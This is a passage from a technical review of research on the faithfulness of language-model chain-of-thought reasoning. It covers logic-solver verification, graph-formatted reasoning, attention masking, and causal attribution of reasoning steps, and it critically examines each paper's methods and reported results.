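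They then trained the model to prefer chains that passed over chains that failed. The share of verified chains rose by about four points on each test, while accuracy changed by less than one point. In the 2026 conference version, Feng and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning. Adding VeriCoT's verdict to a reward for right answers raised accuracy by 1.0 point on ProofWriter and 1.4 on BioASQ, in runs of only four steps, according to the paper.

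### When the formula doesn't match the sentence

The solver proves things about formulas, so its proof is only as good as the translation. The paper's example about membrane channels contains a clear mismatch. Its source text reports that channels called gap junctions can deliver large polymer molecules to cells, and suggests using them for large drug molecules. VeriCoT's premise is much stronger:

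```
∀c,m. (GapJunction(c) ∧ LargeDrugMolecule(m)) → CanEnter(m, c)   (the main part, symbols shortened)
```

This means that every large drug molecule can enter every gap junction. The step that relied on it passed.

A translation can also make a step too easy to verify. In the mouse puzzle, one step argues that since the tiger visits the mouse, and anything that visits the mouse makes it big, the mouse is big. VeriCoT translated this as "if the tiger visits the mouse and the rule holds, then the mouse is big". That formula is true whatever the facts are, so it passes without any premises. The solver confirmed that the inference has a valid form, but not that the mouse is big. In the 2026 version, VeriCoT translated the chain's final step in the same way, so the solver did not test the answer until the model revised the chain.

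As a precaution, VeriCoT's model records which words each part of a formula translates and rewrites premises that fail to express the meaning of newly declared symbols. But Feng and colleagues do not report how often the finished translations were accurate, and they acknowledge that a proof cannot guarantee the original sentences or premises.

Other work has tried to check the translations separately. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) shows that checking for the expected verdict is not enough, because reversing a ">" to a "<" can change the meaning without changing the verdict. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), a model translates the formulas into English and back, and a solver tests whether the new formulas are equivalent to the old ones. All 64 software requirements in the test passed, some after repairs. However, a misreading preserved in both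 directions would also pass.

*FOL-Proof* (2026) compares a formula with readings derived from the sentence by linguistic analysis, and abstains when the comparison is inconclusive. This at least distinguishes a bad translation from an unchecked one, provided the derived readings are acceptable. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) still describes checking a translation's meaning, rather than its syntax, as an open challenge.

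### Consistent premises can be false

VeriCoT discards a premise only if it conflicts with the established statements. "The sky is purple" would survive in a chain about tax law. Feng and colleagues therefore added an optional check in which a language model judges the premises:

| Judgment | ProofWriter (%) | BioASQ (%) | SARA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source supports the premise | 96.4 | 87.3 | 93.5 |
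| The common-knowledge premise is acceptable | 90.5 | 93.0 | 83.9 |
| The common-knowledge premise is necessary | 77.4 | 81.1 | 77.0 |

These rates are for single premises, but a chain needs all of its premises to be good. If the errors were independent, all four premises would be good in only about 62% of SARA chains with two premises from the source and two from common knowledge. The judge also found about one in five common-knowledge premises unnecessary (last row), so VeriCoT's premises often don't form a support set.

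The judge applies a looser test to premises labelled as common knowledge, which the source does not have to support. In the tax-law example, VeriCoT gave this label to the premise that a particular section of the statute covers anyone who does agricultural work. That is a claim about what the statute means, so it should have faced the stricter test.

Even a set of premises that passes the solver's consistency test can be absurd. After revision, the chain about membrane channels had premises that said, in effect:

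- Cx43 channels are hemichannels, and they admit large molecules.
- Hemichannels admit nothing heavier than 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular weight).
- Every large molecule is heavier than 1,000 daltons.

These premises imply that if even one Cx43 channel exists, large molecules do not. The premises can all be true in a world without large molecules, so the solver finds no contradiction. The last step claims that a Cx43 channel exists, but the printed premises do not entail this. The paper reports that the step passed, so the listing may omit something.

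Much ordinary reasoning also isn't deductive. Suppose someone argues that a lamp lit up when they wired it through a pipe, so the pipe probably conducts electricity. The observation makes the conclusion likely but doesn't entail it, because a stray wire might have completed the circuit. VeriCoT can reject this step as ungrounded, or the model can supply the premise that a lamp lights only if everything it is wired through conducts. The step then passes, but it uses a stronger premise than the speaker relied on, and the conclusion loses the word "probably". This may be one reason so few chains passed on BioASQ and SARA, where evidence and interpretation matter more than in rule puzzles.

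### Checking an answer, or producing it

VeriCoT's solver checks a justification for an answer the model has already given. In *Logic-LM* (2023), the solver produces the answer. A language model translates the problem and question into a formal language, the solver derives the result, and an interpreter translates the result into English. Faithful Chain-of-Thought, which *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) describes, also starts by translating the question into a formal language, such as Python or Datalog.

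For Charlie's question, Logic-LM would translate the facts and the document's rule, and the solver would derive that he qualifies. The two designs respond differently to the same changes:

| Change | VeriCoT | Logic-LM |
|---|---|---|
| The model translates "under 21" as "under 12" | Step 3 loses its support, but the answer is still "yes" | The solver no longer derives that Charlie qualifies |
| Someone deletes the rule from the formulas | Step 3 becomes ungrounded, but the answer is still "yes" | The solver no longer derives that Charlie qualifies |

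A verified chain therefore shows that the premises support the answer, but not that the model used them. Conversely, Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026) point out in *NSF-CoT* that tests of whether changing a chain changes the answer often don't check whether the steps are supported.

*Logic-LM* describes its reasoning as faithful as long as the translation is correct, but this condition is stricter than faithfulness requires. If the model translated "under 21" as "under 12", the solver would answer a different question, but its derivation would still accurately show how it reached its result. The derivation does not show why the model chose that translation, just as Selection-Inference does not show why the model chose particular sentences.

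A solver that produces the answer also cannot reach one when the text omits an obvious fact it needs, such as that a father is a parent. ARGOS, from *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (2026), adds common-sense clauses, and sometimes takes its answer from sampled chains of thought instead of the solver. In a manual check limited to correctly answered questions, the reasoning was sound 85% of the time with ARGOS, compared with 72% for ordinary chains of thought from the same small Llama model. In every checked case where the solver produced the answer, the added clauses were correct, useful and new. The paper calls such reasoning "faithful", but the check assessed only whether the reasoning was correct.

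## Training and attention masks that make a model follow the structure

A logic solver can confirm that an answer follows from its stated premises, but the model may have reached that answer in another way. Some researchers have therefore tried to change how the model reasons, either by training it to write a graph before it answers or by altering its self-attention so that it draws more on the text meant to support the answer.

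### Teaching a model to write a graph

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chains to Graphs*, trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to write its reasoning as a graph, a method they call Self-Graph Reasoning (SGR). They made the training examples from LogiQA's exam questions in three steps:

1. GPT-4o receives a question and its correct answer, and writes a short graph leading to that answer. It does this three times, with a high randomness setting so that the graphs differ.
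2. A second prompt, which also includes the correct answer, asks for the three graphs to be merged into one that branches at least once.
3. The researchers keep the merged graph only if it ends in the correct answer. They kept 9,869 of 12,547.

Chen and colleagues describe the remaining examples as logically consistent, but the filter checks only the final answer, so a graph with a bad step passes if it reaches the right answer. Both prompts also reveal that answer, so GPT-4o can work backward from it.

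The training uses LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. It minimises −log P(graph, answer | question), summed over the examples, so the model learns to write the graph first and then the answer. Each line of the output is one edge. In the paper's example, Alice has four brothers and three sisters, and the question is how many sisters each brother has. The trained model's output, with the wording shortened, was:

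```
Alice exists                  -> leads to -> consider her family
consider her family           -> leads to -> identify her siblings
identify her siblings         -> leads to -> 4 brothers
identify her siblings         -> leads to -> 3 sisters + Alice
4 brothers                    -> leads to -> the question is about sisters
3 sisters + Alice             -> leads to -> a brother's sisters include Alice
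a brother's sisters include Alice  -> leads to -> 3 + 1
3 + 1                         -> leads to -> each brother has 4 sisters
answer: 4
```

Every node after the first in this graph has exactly one parent, although the paper describes the graph as combining information from several earlier nodes. The graph is a chain with a side branch about the brothers that never rejoins it. The format allows a node to have two parents but has no hyperedges. Some nodes are not premises. For example, "Consider her family" is an instruction, so it can't be true or false.

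| Test | Llama 3.3 70B (%) | With SGR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LogiQA (exam logic) | 64.01 | 69.91 |
| AIW (puzzles like the one about Alice) | 19.50 | 57.50 |
| AR-LSAT (law-school logic games) | 31.30 | 31.74 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 63.55 | 78.81 |
| MathQA (maths problems) | 38.09 | 67.17 |
| Average | 43.29 | 61.03 |

The prompt for the original model asked only for an answer, so the 17.74-point gain combines the effects of the graph format, the extra training and writing out any steps at all. Isolating the effect of the graph would require training the same Llama model on ordinary chains of thought, but the paper compares SGR with ordinary chains only in other models. On AIW, chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 1.7 points and Claude 3.5 Haiku's by 5.5, while SGR raised Llama's by 38. However, neither GPT-4o nor Claude received any training for the task. Qwen3-8B,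 a much smaller model that writes ordinary long chains, scored 80.0% on AIW and 80.4% on LogiQA, well above SGR. Chen and colleagues suggest that its training data may have included these public tests.

SGR did not help a smaller Llama model with 8 billion parameters, whose average fell from 33.15% to 32.92%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the right format and the right answer then raised the average to 36.45%, but the model's reasoning became shorter and sometimes skipped steps, which neither reward penalised.

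Chen and colleagues write that the graph constrains the answer to follow from the earlier steps. The method does not enforce this, because the answer tokens can still attend to the question. The paper reports accuracy but does not test faithfulness. One test would be to change "3 + 1" to "3 + 2" in a finished graph and check whether the answer becomes 5.

### Closed solutions in DAG-Math

In *DAG-MATH*, Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026) set out to count flaws like the unused branch in the Alice graph. They prompt a model with four worked examples instead of training it. For each step, the model writes a justification (called the edge), the numbers of the parent steps, and a conclusion (the node).

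One of their problems asks for how many integers k from −300 to 300 the equation 2 log(x − 1) = log k has exactly one real solution. Step 4 reads, slightly shortened:

```
edge      the equation in step 1 contains log(x − 1), so x − 1 > 0
parents   step 1
node      log(x − 1) requires x > 1
```

Removing the logarithms gives (x − 1)² = k, so x = 1 ± √k. Only 1 + √k is greater than 1, so every positive k has exactly one solution, and the answer is 300.

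A solution is "logically closed" if every step except the final answer has at least one outgoing edge, meaning a later step cites it. Suppose a model first concludes that both roots count, then applies the restriction on x and reaches 300. The answer is right, but no later step cites the claim that both roots count, so the solution isn't closed. The Alice graph would fail this test for the same reason.

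The usual measure of accuracy, PASS@1, is the proportion of sampled solutions that end in the right answer. Zhang and colleagues' perfect reasoning rate also requires the solution to be closed:

```
perfect reasoning rate  =  average of ( closed × correct )      each is 1 or 0
```

They illustrate the difference with two chains of reasoning that share their first step, only one of which ends in the right answer. Suppose each chain has five steps, and a model repeatedly chooses at random which chain to take the next step from. Half the time, it reaches the right ending before the wrong one. But its chance of doing so without a stray step from the other chain is (1/2)⁴, or about 6%.

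The next table gives their results for Google's Gemini 2.5 models on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. In thinking mode, the model reasons at length before writing the solution, and only the solution counts. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Right answer (%) | Right answer and closed (%) | Closed among right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | 52.4 | 17.0 | 32 |
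| Flash, thinking | 64.0 | 35.9 | 56 |
| Flash-Lite | 37.4 | 15.9 | 43 |
| Flash-Lite, thinking | 49.2 | 24.5 | 50 |

Zhang and colleagues take the gap as a sign that models partly find answers by search instead of rigorous inference. But an unused step doesn't make the remaining steps less rigorous. For example, a solution would fail if the model checked its answer by a second method and didn't cite the check.

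Conversely, a closed solution can contain invalid steps. If two arithmetic errors cancel out and later steps cite both results, the solution still counts as perfect. The cited steps in a closed solution also may not form a support set, because a step can cite a premise it doesn't need.

Closure is at least a fairly stable description of the text. When Zhang and colleagues used different models to extract the graph from the same kind of solution, a summary score based on closure stayed between 23.8% and 25.5%. They did not test whether the answers depended on the steps.

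### CASE trains the answer to follow the reasoning

Neither method hides the question while the model writes its answer, so the answer can contradict the model's reasoning. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the question asks what students can determine by observing two fossils. One model wrote that it was the relative age, "not the exact age", and then chose the option "the exact age of the fossils".

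CASE aims for the causal chain Z → X → Y, where Z is the instruction (here, the question), X is the written reasoning and Y is the answer. The question should affect the answer only through the reasoning:

```
p(y | z, x)  =  p(y | x)
```

In other words, once the reasoning is fixed, changing the question should make no difference to the answer. To encourage this, Wang and colleagues fine-tune the model on four versions of each example:

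| Question | Reasoning | Answer to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Correct | Correct |
| Original | Argues for a wrong answer | That wrong answer |
| Adds that an MIT professor believes a wrong answer | Correct | Correct |
| Removed | Correct | Correct |

The second version trains the model to change its answer when the reasoning changes, and the last two train it to keep its answer when only the question changes. In these three versions, the loss covers only the answer tokens, so the model does not learn to write the false reasoning. CASE's training differs from fine-tuning on a measure of dependence because CASE rewards only particular answers.

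The model could still draw on the question after this training, so CASE adds a mask while the model writes its answer:

```
Aᵢⱼ = −∞     for every answer position i and every question position j,
             in every layer and head
```

Here A is the attention score before the softmax, so the mask has the same effect as deleting edges in graph attention. The reasoning tokens can still attend to the question. CASE's structure therefore has only three nodes, each a whole block of text, and does not restrict which premises a reasoning step can use.

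The mask also leaves some of the input visible. On multiple-choice questions, the answer options stay visible so that the model can select one. On true-or-false questions, CASE masks only 80% of the question's tokens, because the model needs information about the statement it has to classify.

### What the faithfulness scores measure

Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness with four interventions on 500 questions from each dataset. They replaced the reasoning with dots, cut it off after each sentence, replaced it with reasoning for another answer, or replaced the question while keeping the reasoning. The last intervention should leave the answer unchanged, while the others should change it. The overall score is the geometric mean of the four results, after subtracting the last one from 1.

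The next table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The middle columns show how much the answers changed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Dots | Cut off early | New reasoning | New question | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.2 | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.962 | 0.358 | 0.165 |
| Training only | 94.6 | 0.078 | 0.037 | 0.994 | 0.230 | 0.217 |
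| Mask only | 93.4 | 0.610 | 0.266 | 0.968 | 0.018 | 0.627 |
| CASE | 94.4 | 0.636 | 0.281 | 0.976 | 0.002 | 0.646 |

The original model changed only 4% of its answers when it received dots in place of reasoning, but 96% when it received reasoning for another answer. It could answer these easy questions without the reasoning, yet it followed the reasoning when that led to a different answer. The answer had two supports, as in the pipe example with the electrician's measurement.

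Wang and colleagues tested three models on four datasets, and CASE had the highest overall faithfulness score in all 12 combinations. Its average accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 74.8% for the strongest competing methods and, from the paper's figures, 70.3% for the original models. The mask produced most of the gain in faithfulness, while training helped protect accuracy. For a small reasoning model from DeepSeek, the mask alone lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy from 85.6% to 80.8%, while the mask and training together raised it to 87.4%.

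Some of the gain in the scores follows directly from the mask. When dots replace the reasoning and the mask hides the question, the model has little to use besides the answer options. Guessing among four options would change about 75% of answers, so CASE's 64% mostly shows that the model does poorly when both are missing. The test with a new question is more informative because the reasoning tokens can still attend to that question and pass on information from it. On ARC-Easy, the new question changed only 0.2% of answers.

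The results were worse on StrategyQA, which has true-or-false questions. With CASE, a new question changed 48.0% of Llama's answers, up from 38.2% for the original model, and 36.6% of Qwen3-8B's, up from 19.8%. The dots changed 99.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers. Guessing between "true" and "false" would change only about half, so many of the new outputs were probably not valid answers, and the high score is not good evidence of faithfulness.

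### What stays in the reasoning tokens

Wang and colleagues prove that the mask removes the direct path from the question to the answer:

```
p(y | z, h)  =  p(y | h)
```

Here h stands for the vectors at the reasoning positions, but their definition of faithfulness uses x, the written reasoning. The model computed those vectors while it could attend to the question, so they can contain information that the words don't express. Suppose the model writes "the pipe is metal". The vector for "metal" may also encode that the pipe is copper and that copper conducts. The model can then use that information in its answer by attending to "metal", even though the mask hides "copper" in the question.

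The researchers acknowledge that the mask does not remove this information, and they count it as part of the reasoning path, but someone reading the reasoning can't see it. The vectors of the visible answer options can also contain information from the question, because the options come after it in the paper's examples.

A further test on StrategyQA may show such a leak. Wang and colleagues took Llama after CASE's training and varied how much of the question they masked. A new question changed 22.6% of answers with no masking and 65.0% with the whole question masked. When the whole question was masked, the answer tokens could not attend to it, and the written reasoning was the same, so any effect of the new question must have come through vectors at other positions. But the model may have been guessing, because it could no longer tell which statement to judge. Guessing would change about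 half the answers, and invalid outputs could account for the rest of the 65.0%.

Deleting the question and recomputing the vectors from the written reasoning would close this path. FaiRR and Selection-Inference do something similar by passing only selected sentences to the module that writes a conclusion. When Wang and colleagues tried deletion after the same training, the overall faithfulness score on ARC-Easy was 0.374, compared with 0.646 for the mask. They attribute the lower score to the loss of the original vectors.

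But replacing the question still changed 20.2% of answers after deletion, when it should have had no effect. The new questions may have come with new answer options that stayed visible. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that masking is more faithful than deletion, which is stricter in principle.

### Linking rule labels to their rules

CASE blocks attention to a large piece of text. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention*, instead adjust attention to individual rules. They use logic puzzles in which each rule has a label, and prompt the model to cite the labels as it reasons:

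```
(Rule14)   If something is round then it is red.
...
"Gary is round", Rule14   =>   "Gary is red"
```

The rule's text may be far from the place where the model cites its label. Attention-Aware Intervention (AAI) tries to strengthen the connection between them without further training. It first selects attention heads in which tokens mostly attend to themselves, or in which one phrase attends to an earlier copy of itself. These make up 7–20% of all heads. In the selected heads, AAI changes the scores before the softmax:

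| Connection | Change to the score |
|---|---|
| From a label to the text of its own rule | Add c × (the head's median score) + b |
| From a label to the text of another rule | Set to −∞ |
| Any other connection | None |

The default settings are c = 1 and b = 0. Suppose "Rule14" can attend to a word in its own rule with a score of 1, a word in another rule with a score of 1, and an unrelated word with a score of 0. The attention weights are 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. If the head's median score is 1, AAI raises the first score to 2 and removes the second word, so the weights become 0.88, 0 and 0.12.

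AAI applies these changes while the model reads the prompt, but not while it writes its reasoning. A token can attend only to earlier text, and each rule's label comes before its text, so the boost can work only where a label appears again later. In these prompts, that happens in the worked examples. AAI can block connections between the rules of the new puzzle, but it doesn't directly strengthen the model's citations of those rules.

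The effect on accuracy was small but mostly positive. Across three models and four logic tests, AAI improved nine of the 12 scores, left two unchanged and lowered one. The largest gain was 3.0 points. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on 600 ProofWriter puzzles rose from 79.67% to 82.50%, a gain of 17 correct answers.

AAI comes closer than CASE to following premise links, since a cited rule is a premise. But AAI connects a rule's label to its text rather than a conclusion to its premises, and the model still chooses which rules to cite. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that AAI supports more faithful reasoning, but they measured only accuracy.

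### Hiding finished scratch work

Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning*, also hide part of the text, but mainly to save memory. They split a million worked solutions to maths problems at words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", then had a larger Llama model summarise each piece in a sentence or two. A model trained on the result alternates between "try" blocks of scratch work and "outcome" blocks of conclusions.

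A second round of training adds a mask. If a try block begins at position s and ends just before position e, and its outcome ends at position o, then position q cannot attend to position k when

```
q ≥ o   and   s ≤ k < e
```

For example, if the scratch work (the try block) occupies positions 100–799 and its outcome occupies 800–899, the model can attend to the outcome but not to the scratch work from position 900 on. When the trained model solves a new problem, the system deletes each try block once its outcome is complete. The average try block has about 689 tokens and the average outcome has 103, which is 85% shorter.

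| Llama-Nemotron-8B, average of seven maths tests | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary solutions | 71.0 |
| Trained with try and outcome blocks | 73.6 |
| The same, with the outcomes replaced by blanks | 72.2 |
| Trained with both blocks, then masked and pruned | 67.2 |

Blanks that kept the text the same length without adding information produced nearly half of the 2.6-point gain. A Qwen model gained 5.1 points from the block format, but more than half of that came from AIME 2024, where it solved 16 of 30 problems instead of 10.

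Hiding the scratch work reduced accuracy by 6.4 points, leaving it lower than with ordinary training. Sarwar and colleagues suggest that some cuts fell in the middle of a step and that some summaries missed the step's conclusion. If so, later steps depended on scratch work that the outcomes left out.

As in CASE, later tokens can still get some of the hidden information indirectly, because the model computed each outcome's vectors while it could attend to the scratch work. This helps save memory, but the outcomes' words may not show everything that later steps use. The question and all earlier outcomes also stay visible, so the final answer can skip any of them. Sarwar and colleagues did not measure faithfulness.

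### Blocks of text or premise links

| Method | What it controls | Does it enforce premise links? | Faithfulness tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGR | The format of the reasoning | No, the model only writes them | No |
| DAG-Math | The format of the reasoning | No, the model only writes them | No |
| CASE | Attention from the answer to the question | No, only blocks of text | Yes, with four interventions |
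| AAI | Attention from rule labels to rules | Partly, between a label and its rule | No |
| Structured Thoughts | Attention to finished scratch work | No, only blocks of text | No |

In principle, an attention mask could restrict each step to the premises it links to. Natural Program already has the model list a step's premises before writing the step, so the mask could hide everything else until the step is complete. In the example about pens and notebooks, step 4 could then attend only to steps 2 and 3. If the mask applied to every step at every layer, information could reach a step only through these links.

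Even with this mask, a step could use information that its written premises don't contain. Information from step 1 could reach step 4 through the vectors of step 2 without appearing in step 2's words. The model also writes the list of premises while attending to all the earlier text, so if the step could attend to that list, the list's vectors could pass on information from statements that the mask was supposed to hide.

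## Do the stated links between steps match their causal effects?

Most reasoning models write without a mask that ties each step to its premises, so their text may not show what each step depends on. Researchers can check this by comparing two graphs of the same chain, one built by reading the text and one built by intervening on its steps. If the text is faithful, the two graphs should largely agree.

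### Labelling every link in a long trace

PARC's premise links record one relation, between a premise and the step it supports. The long traces of reasoning models also contain plans, doubts, restarts and corrections. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, therefore defined eight types of node: planning, fact, reasoning, restatement, assumption, example, reflection and conclusion. A node is usually a sentence, but a sentence that states a result and then proposes to check it becomes two nodes. The 14 types of edge fall into four groups:

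| Group | Edge types | What the edges record |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | infer, execute, restate, elaborate-fact, exemplify | How a step comes from earlier premises, plans or facts |
| Plan | proceed, verify, decompose, backtrack | What prompts a plan, a check, a subplan or a change of plan |
| Reflect | positive, negative, uncertain | The attitude of a comment to an earlier step |
| Validate | support, attack | Whether a later claim agrees or conflicts with an earlier one |

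If a model corrects itself in the example about pens, the graph might look like this:

```
1  6 × 12 = 62 pens          reasoning
2  Wait, let me check that.  planning     1 ─verify──► 2
3  6 × 12 = 72 pens          reasoning    2 ─execute─► 3     1 ─attack─► 3
4  72 × $2 = $144            reasoning    3 ─infer───► 4
```

Only the last edge runs from a premise to a conclusion. A graph with a single type of edge would either leave out the correction or make step 1 look like a reason for step 3.

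Four of the authors labelled 31 traces by hand, about 2,100 steps in all, with two people working separately on each trace. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was high, at 0.89 for nodes and 0.92 for edges, but the annotators knew the scheme well and started from the same division into nodes, so outsiders might agree less.

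Language models then labelled 1,260 traces containing 247,700 steps in total. Five models had written these traces while answering questions from the AIME mathematics competition, the GPQA science benchmark and a set of debate topics. The labelling models identified nodes more accurately than edges. On the hand-labelled traces, the best F1 score was 86.5% for nodes, from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and 64.6% for edges, from Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reached 57.4% for edges. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the human edge labels at an alpha of 0.68, compared with 0.92 between people.

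A second check gave a higher edge score, 86.9%, but in that check a person corrected the machine's labels. People correcting a graph tend to leave any defensible edge in place, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that labelling from scratch would probably lower the agreement. Because of technical failures, they also used the weaker Gemini 3 Flash for the edges of 289 traces. Many individual edges in the large collection would therefore differ from those a careful reader would draw.

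### Errors that lead nowhere in the text

Lee and colleagues used the graphs to trace what happened to mistakes. A language model judged whether each reasoning node was correct, given the nodes within two edges of it. An error counted as "unused" if no path led from it to a conclusion.

| Model | Trained as a reasoning model? | Unused errors, AIME (%) | Unused errors, GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
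| QwQ-32B | Yes | 79.7 | 82.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| GPT-oss-120B | Yes | 63.9 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | No | 33.7 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 90.0 | 28.9 |

For the three reasoning models, the paper reports that 79.6% of errors were unused, 14.4% led to a wrong answer and 6.0% fed into an answer that was still right. These figures seem to give all six combinations of model and test equal weight. Pooling the 8,134 errors instead gives 82.8%, 11.2% and 6.0%. With either weighting, most errors were unused, and DeepSeek-V3's result on AIME shows that this is not limited to reasoning models.

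The finding held up in two checks. The authors read 30 unused errors and attributed only 10% of them to a missing edge. In 40% the model had switched to a different approach, and in 33% it had corrected the step. When GPT-5.1 relabelled DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces, the share of errors that were unused barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.7%. But the share of errors that led to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%, so how the remaining errors are classified depends heavily on which model draws the graph. The error labels are also imperfect, since about 20% of the 153 flagged steps that the authors examined were not errors.

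Corrections in the middle of a trace seem to be useful. When a later step explicitly contradicted an earlier one, 84% of the replacements were correct, compared with 64% of the originals. Short comments such as "looks good" were also somewhat informative about whether a step was correct. On AIME and GPQA, steps that received a positive comment were correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 66.2% for uncertain comments and 45.6% for negative ones.

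This is a good reason not to reject the answer to a long trace because of a single bad step. But the model's computation may still have been influenced by the abandoned steps, because an error with no labelled path to the answer remains in the text, where every later token can attend to it.

### Blocking attention to one step

To compare their graphs with the model's behaviour, Lee and colleagues used a measure from *Thought Anchors*, a 2025 paper by Bogdan, Macar and colleagues. It takes a finished trace and a pair of steps, i and j, with i earlier. The model first processes the trace normally, giving a probability distribution p over possible tokens at each position in step j. It then processes the same trace with attention to step i blocked, giving a new distribution p′. The score compares the two:

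```
influence of i on j  =  average of  log D(p ‖ p′)  over the tokens of step j

D(p ‖ p′)  =  Σ p(token) × log [ p(token) / p′(token) ]      summed over possible tokens
```

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose step i is "6 × 12 = 72 pens" and the model is about to write the 72 in "72 × $2 = $144". The model gives "72" a probability of 0.9 when step i is visible and 0.3 when it is blocked. If we treat all other tokens as one alternative, D is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79. A model that recomputed 6 × 12 from the question would show a smaller change, even though a reader would call step i a premise.

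Lee and colleagues tested whether high scores pick out the pairs of steps that ReasoningFlow links. For QwQ-32B's traces of AIME problems, the scores did better than random choice but no better than a rule that links each step to the few steps just before it. The same was true on GPQA and for Qwen2.5-32B's traces.

One reading is that the text misstates the model's dependencies. For example, the trace may present step 9 as following from step 2 when the model drew on something else. In support, Lee and colleagues examined 30 of the highest-scoring pairs that had no edge in ReasoningFlow. They attributed 23% to annotation errors and found the others either unconnected or connected only through further steps. They conclude that the two kinds of dependency differ. But an indirect connection does not conflict with a high score. In the pen example, step 1 should affect the final total through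 step 2, and a measure of influence may rightly detect that.

The other reading is that the score mostly reflects the distance between steps. It averages over every token in a step, so it includes effects on wording, symbols and punctuation as well as on content, and the preceding sentence influences all of these. Lee and colleagues identify distance as the main reason the scores match the edges. Most ReasoningFlow edges are also short, so a rule that picks the nearest steps is hard to beat. The machine-made edges add noise.

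Some evidence suggests that models represent links that this measure misses. Lee and colleagues cite work by Zhong and colleagues, who trained a classifier on the differences between steps' internal vectors and recovered the inference links in ProofWriter-style puzzles. This shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that the model uses it. The second reading therefore seems at least as likely as the first. A better test would compare "infer" edges alone with unlinked pairs of steps the same distance apart.

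### Deleting a step

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, delete the earlier text instead of blocking attention to it. Their method, AttriCoT, divides the question and the output into units, such as sentences. It removes one unit at a time and records the average log probability that the model gives to the tokens of each remaining unit. It then fits a linear model for each output unit t:

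```
log probability of unit t  ≈  γ  +  Σ score(s, t) × present(s)      over all earlier units s
```

Here present(s) is 1 if unit s is in the text and 0 if AttriCoT has deleted it. If deleting step 1 lowers the average log probability of step 2 from −0.10 to −0.90, the score of step 1 for step 2 is 0.80. When AttriCoT deletes one unit at a time and does not penalize large scores, the linear fit reproduces these individual drops. Each deletion requires one pass through the model and gives the effect on every later unit, so the number of passes grows in proportion to the number of units rather than the number of pairs.

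AttriCoT's score covers only the tokens the model wrote. The Thought Anchors score also rises when blocking a step shifts probability among words the model did not write.

To evaluate the scores, Wei and colleagues ranked the units before a given unit by their importance to it, deleted the top-ranked ones together, and measured how far the given unit's log probability fell. They repeated this with increasingly large deletions, up to 20% of the earlier units, and computed the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means the ranking found units with larger effects. The table gives the results on GSM8K. The first three models were trained to reason using DeepSeek's outputs.

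| Source of the ranking | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen3 8B (DeepSeek) | Qwen3 8B (original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| Thought Anchors, without the logarithm | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Best language model reading the text | 135.8 | 153.5 | 62.1 | 72.1 |

AttriCoT also came first on four other datasets, except that Thought Anchors tied with it on logic puzzles for the original Qwen3 8B. However, the test favours AttriCoT because both the test and AttriCoT's scores are based on deletion.

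The last row bears more directly on whether readers can see causal links. Wei and colleagues had language models, including the much larger GPT-oss-120B, read each trace and rank the earlier units by their importance for generating a later one. These rankings predicted the effects of deletion much less accurately than either kind of intervention did. This is consistent with the view that reading a trace is a poor guide to its causal structure. But the measured effects again include effects on wording, which someone looking for premises would rightly ignore, and the models may have been bad at ranking.

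Deleting one unit at a time can also miss support that has a backup, such as the electrician's measurement in the pipe example. A variant of AttriCoT also deletes pairs of units, but its linear model still adds up their separate effects, so it cannot represent cases where either unit alone is enough. Wei and colleagues list the linear model and the single deletions as limitations.

Their scores suggest that early steps depend heavily on the question, and that this dependence falls as the model builds on its own reasoning, then rises again to a peak between about 50% and 80% of the way through. Stated links could easily hide this pattern. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model has reached an answer and is checking it against the question, but they have not yet tested this explanation.

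### Swapping a step for a known alternative

A drop in probability shows that a step matters, but not that the model used what the step states. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, designed interventions that each predict a particular new answer. Their puzzles consist of facts about invented names, which a model cannot have memorised. A two-step puzzle might look like this:

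```
facts            the mentor of Blick is Norv      the rival of Norv is Tovu
                 the rival of Pell is Quim

to find          the rival of the mentor of Blick

normal run       Step 1: Norv     Step 2: Tovu     answer Tovu

alternative run  the first fact now names Pell, so the model writes "Step 1: Pell"

patched run      the text still has "Step 1: Norv", but with the vectors from "Pell"
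                 predicted answer: Quim
```

The normal run doesn't need the third fact, but the fact allows the model to continue from Pell. The researchers saved the vectors that one layer produced at "Pell" in the alternative run, inserted them at "Norv" in the normal run, and let the model write the rest. The intervention counted as a success only if the answer changed to Quim.

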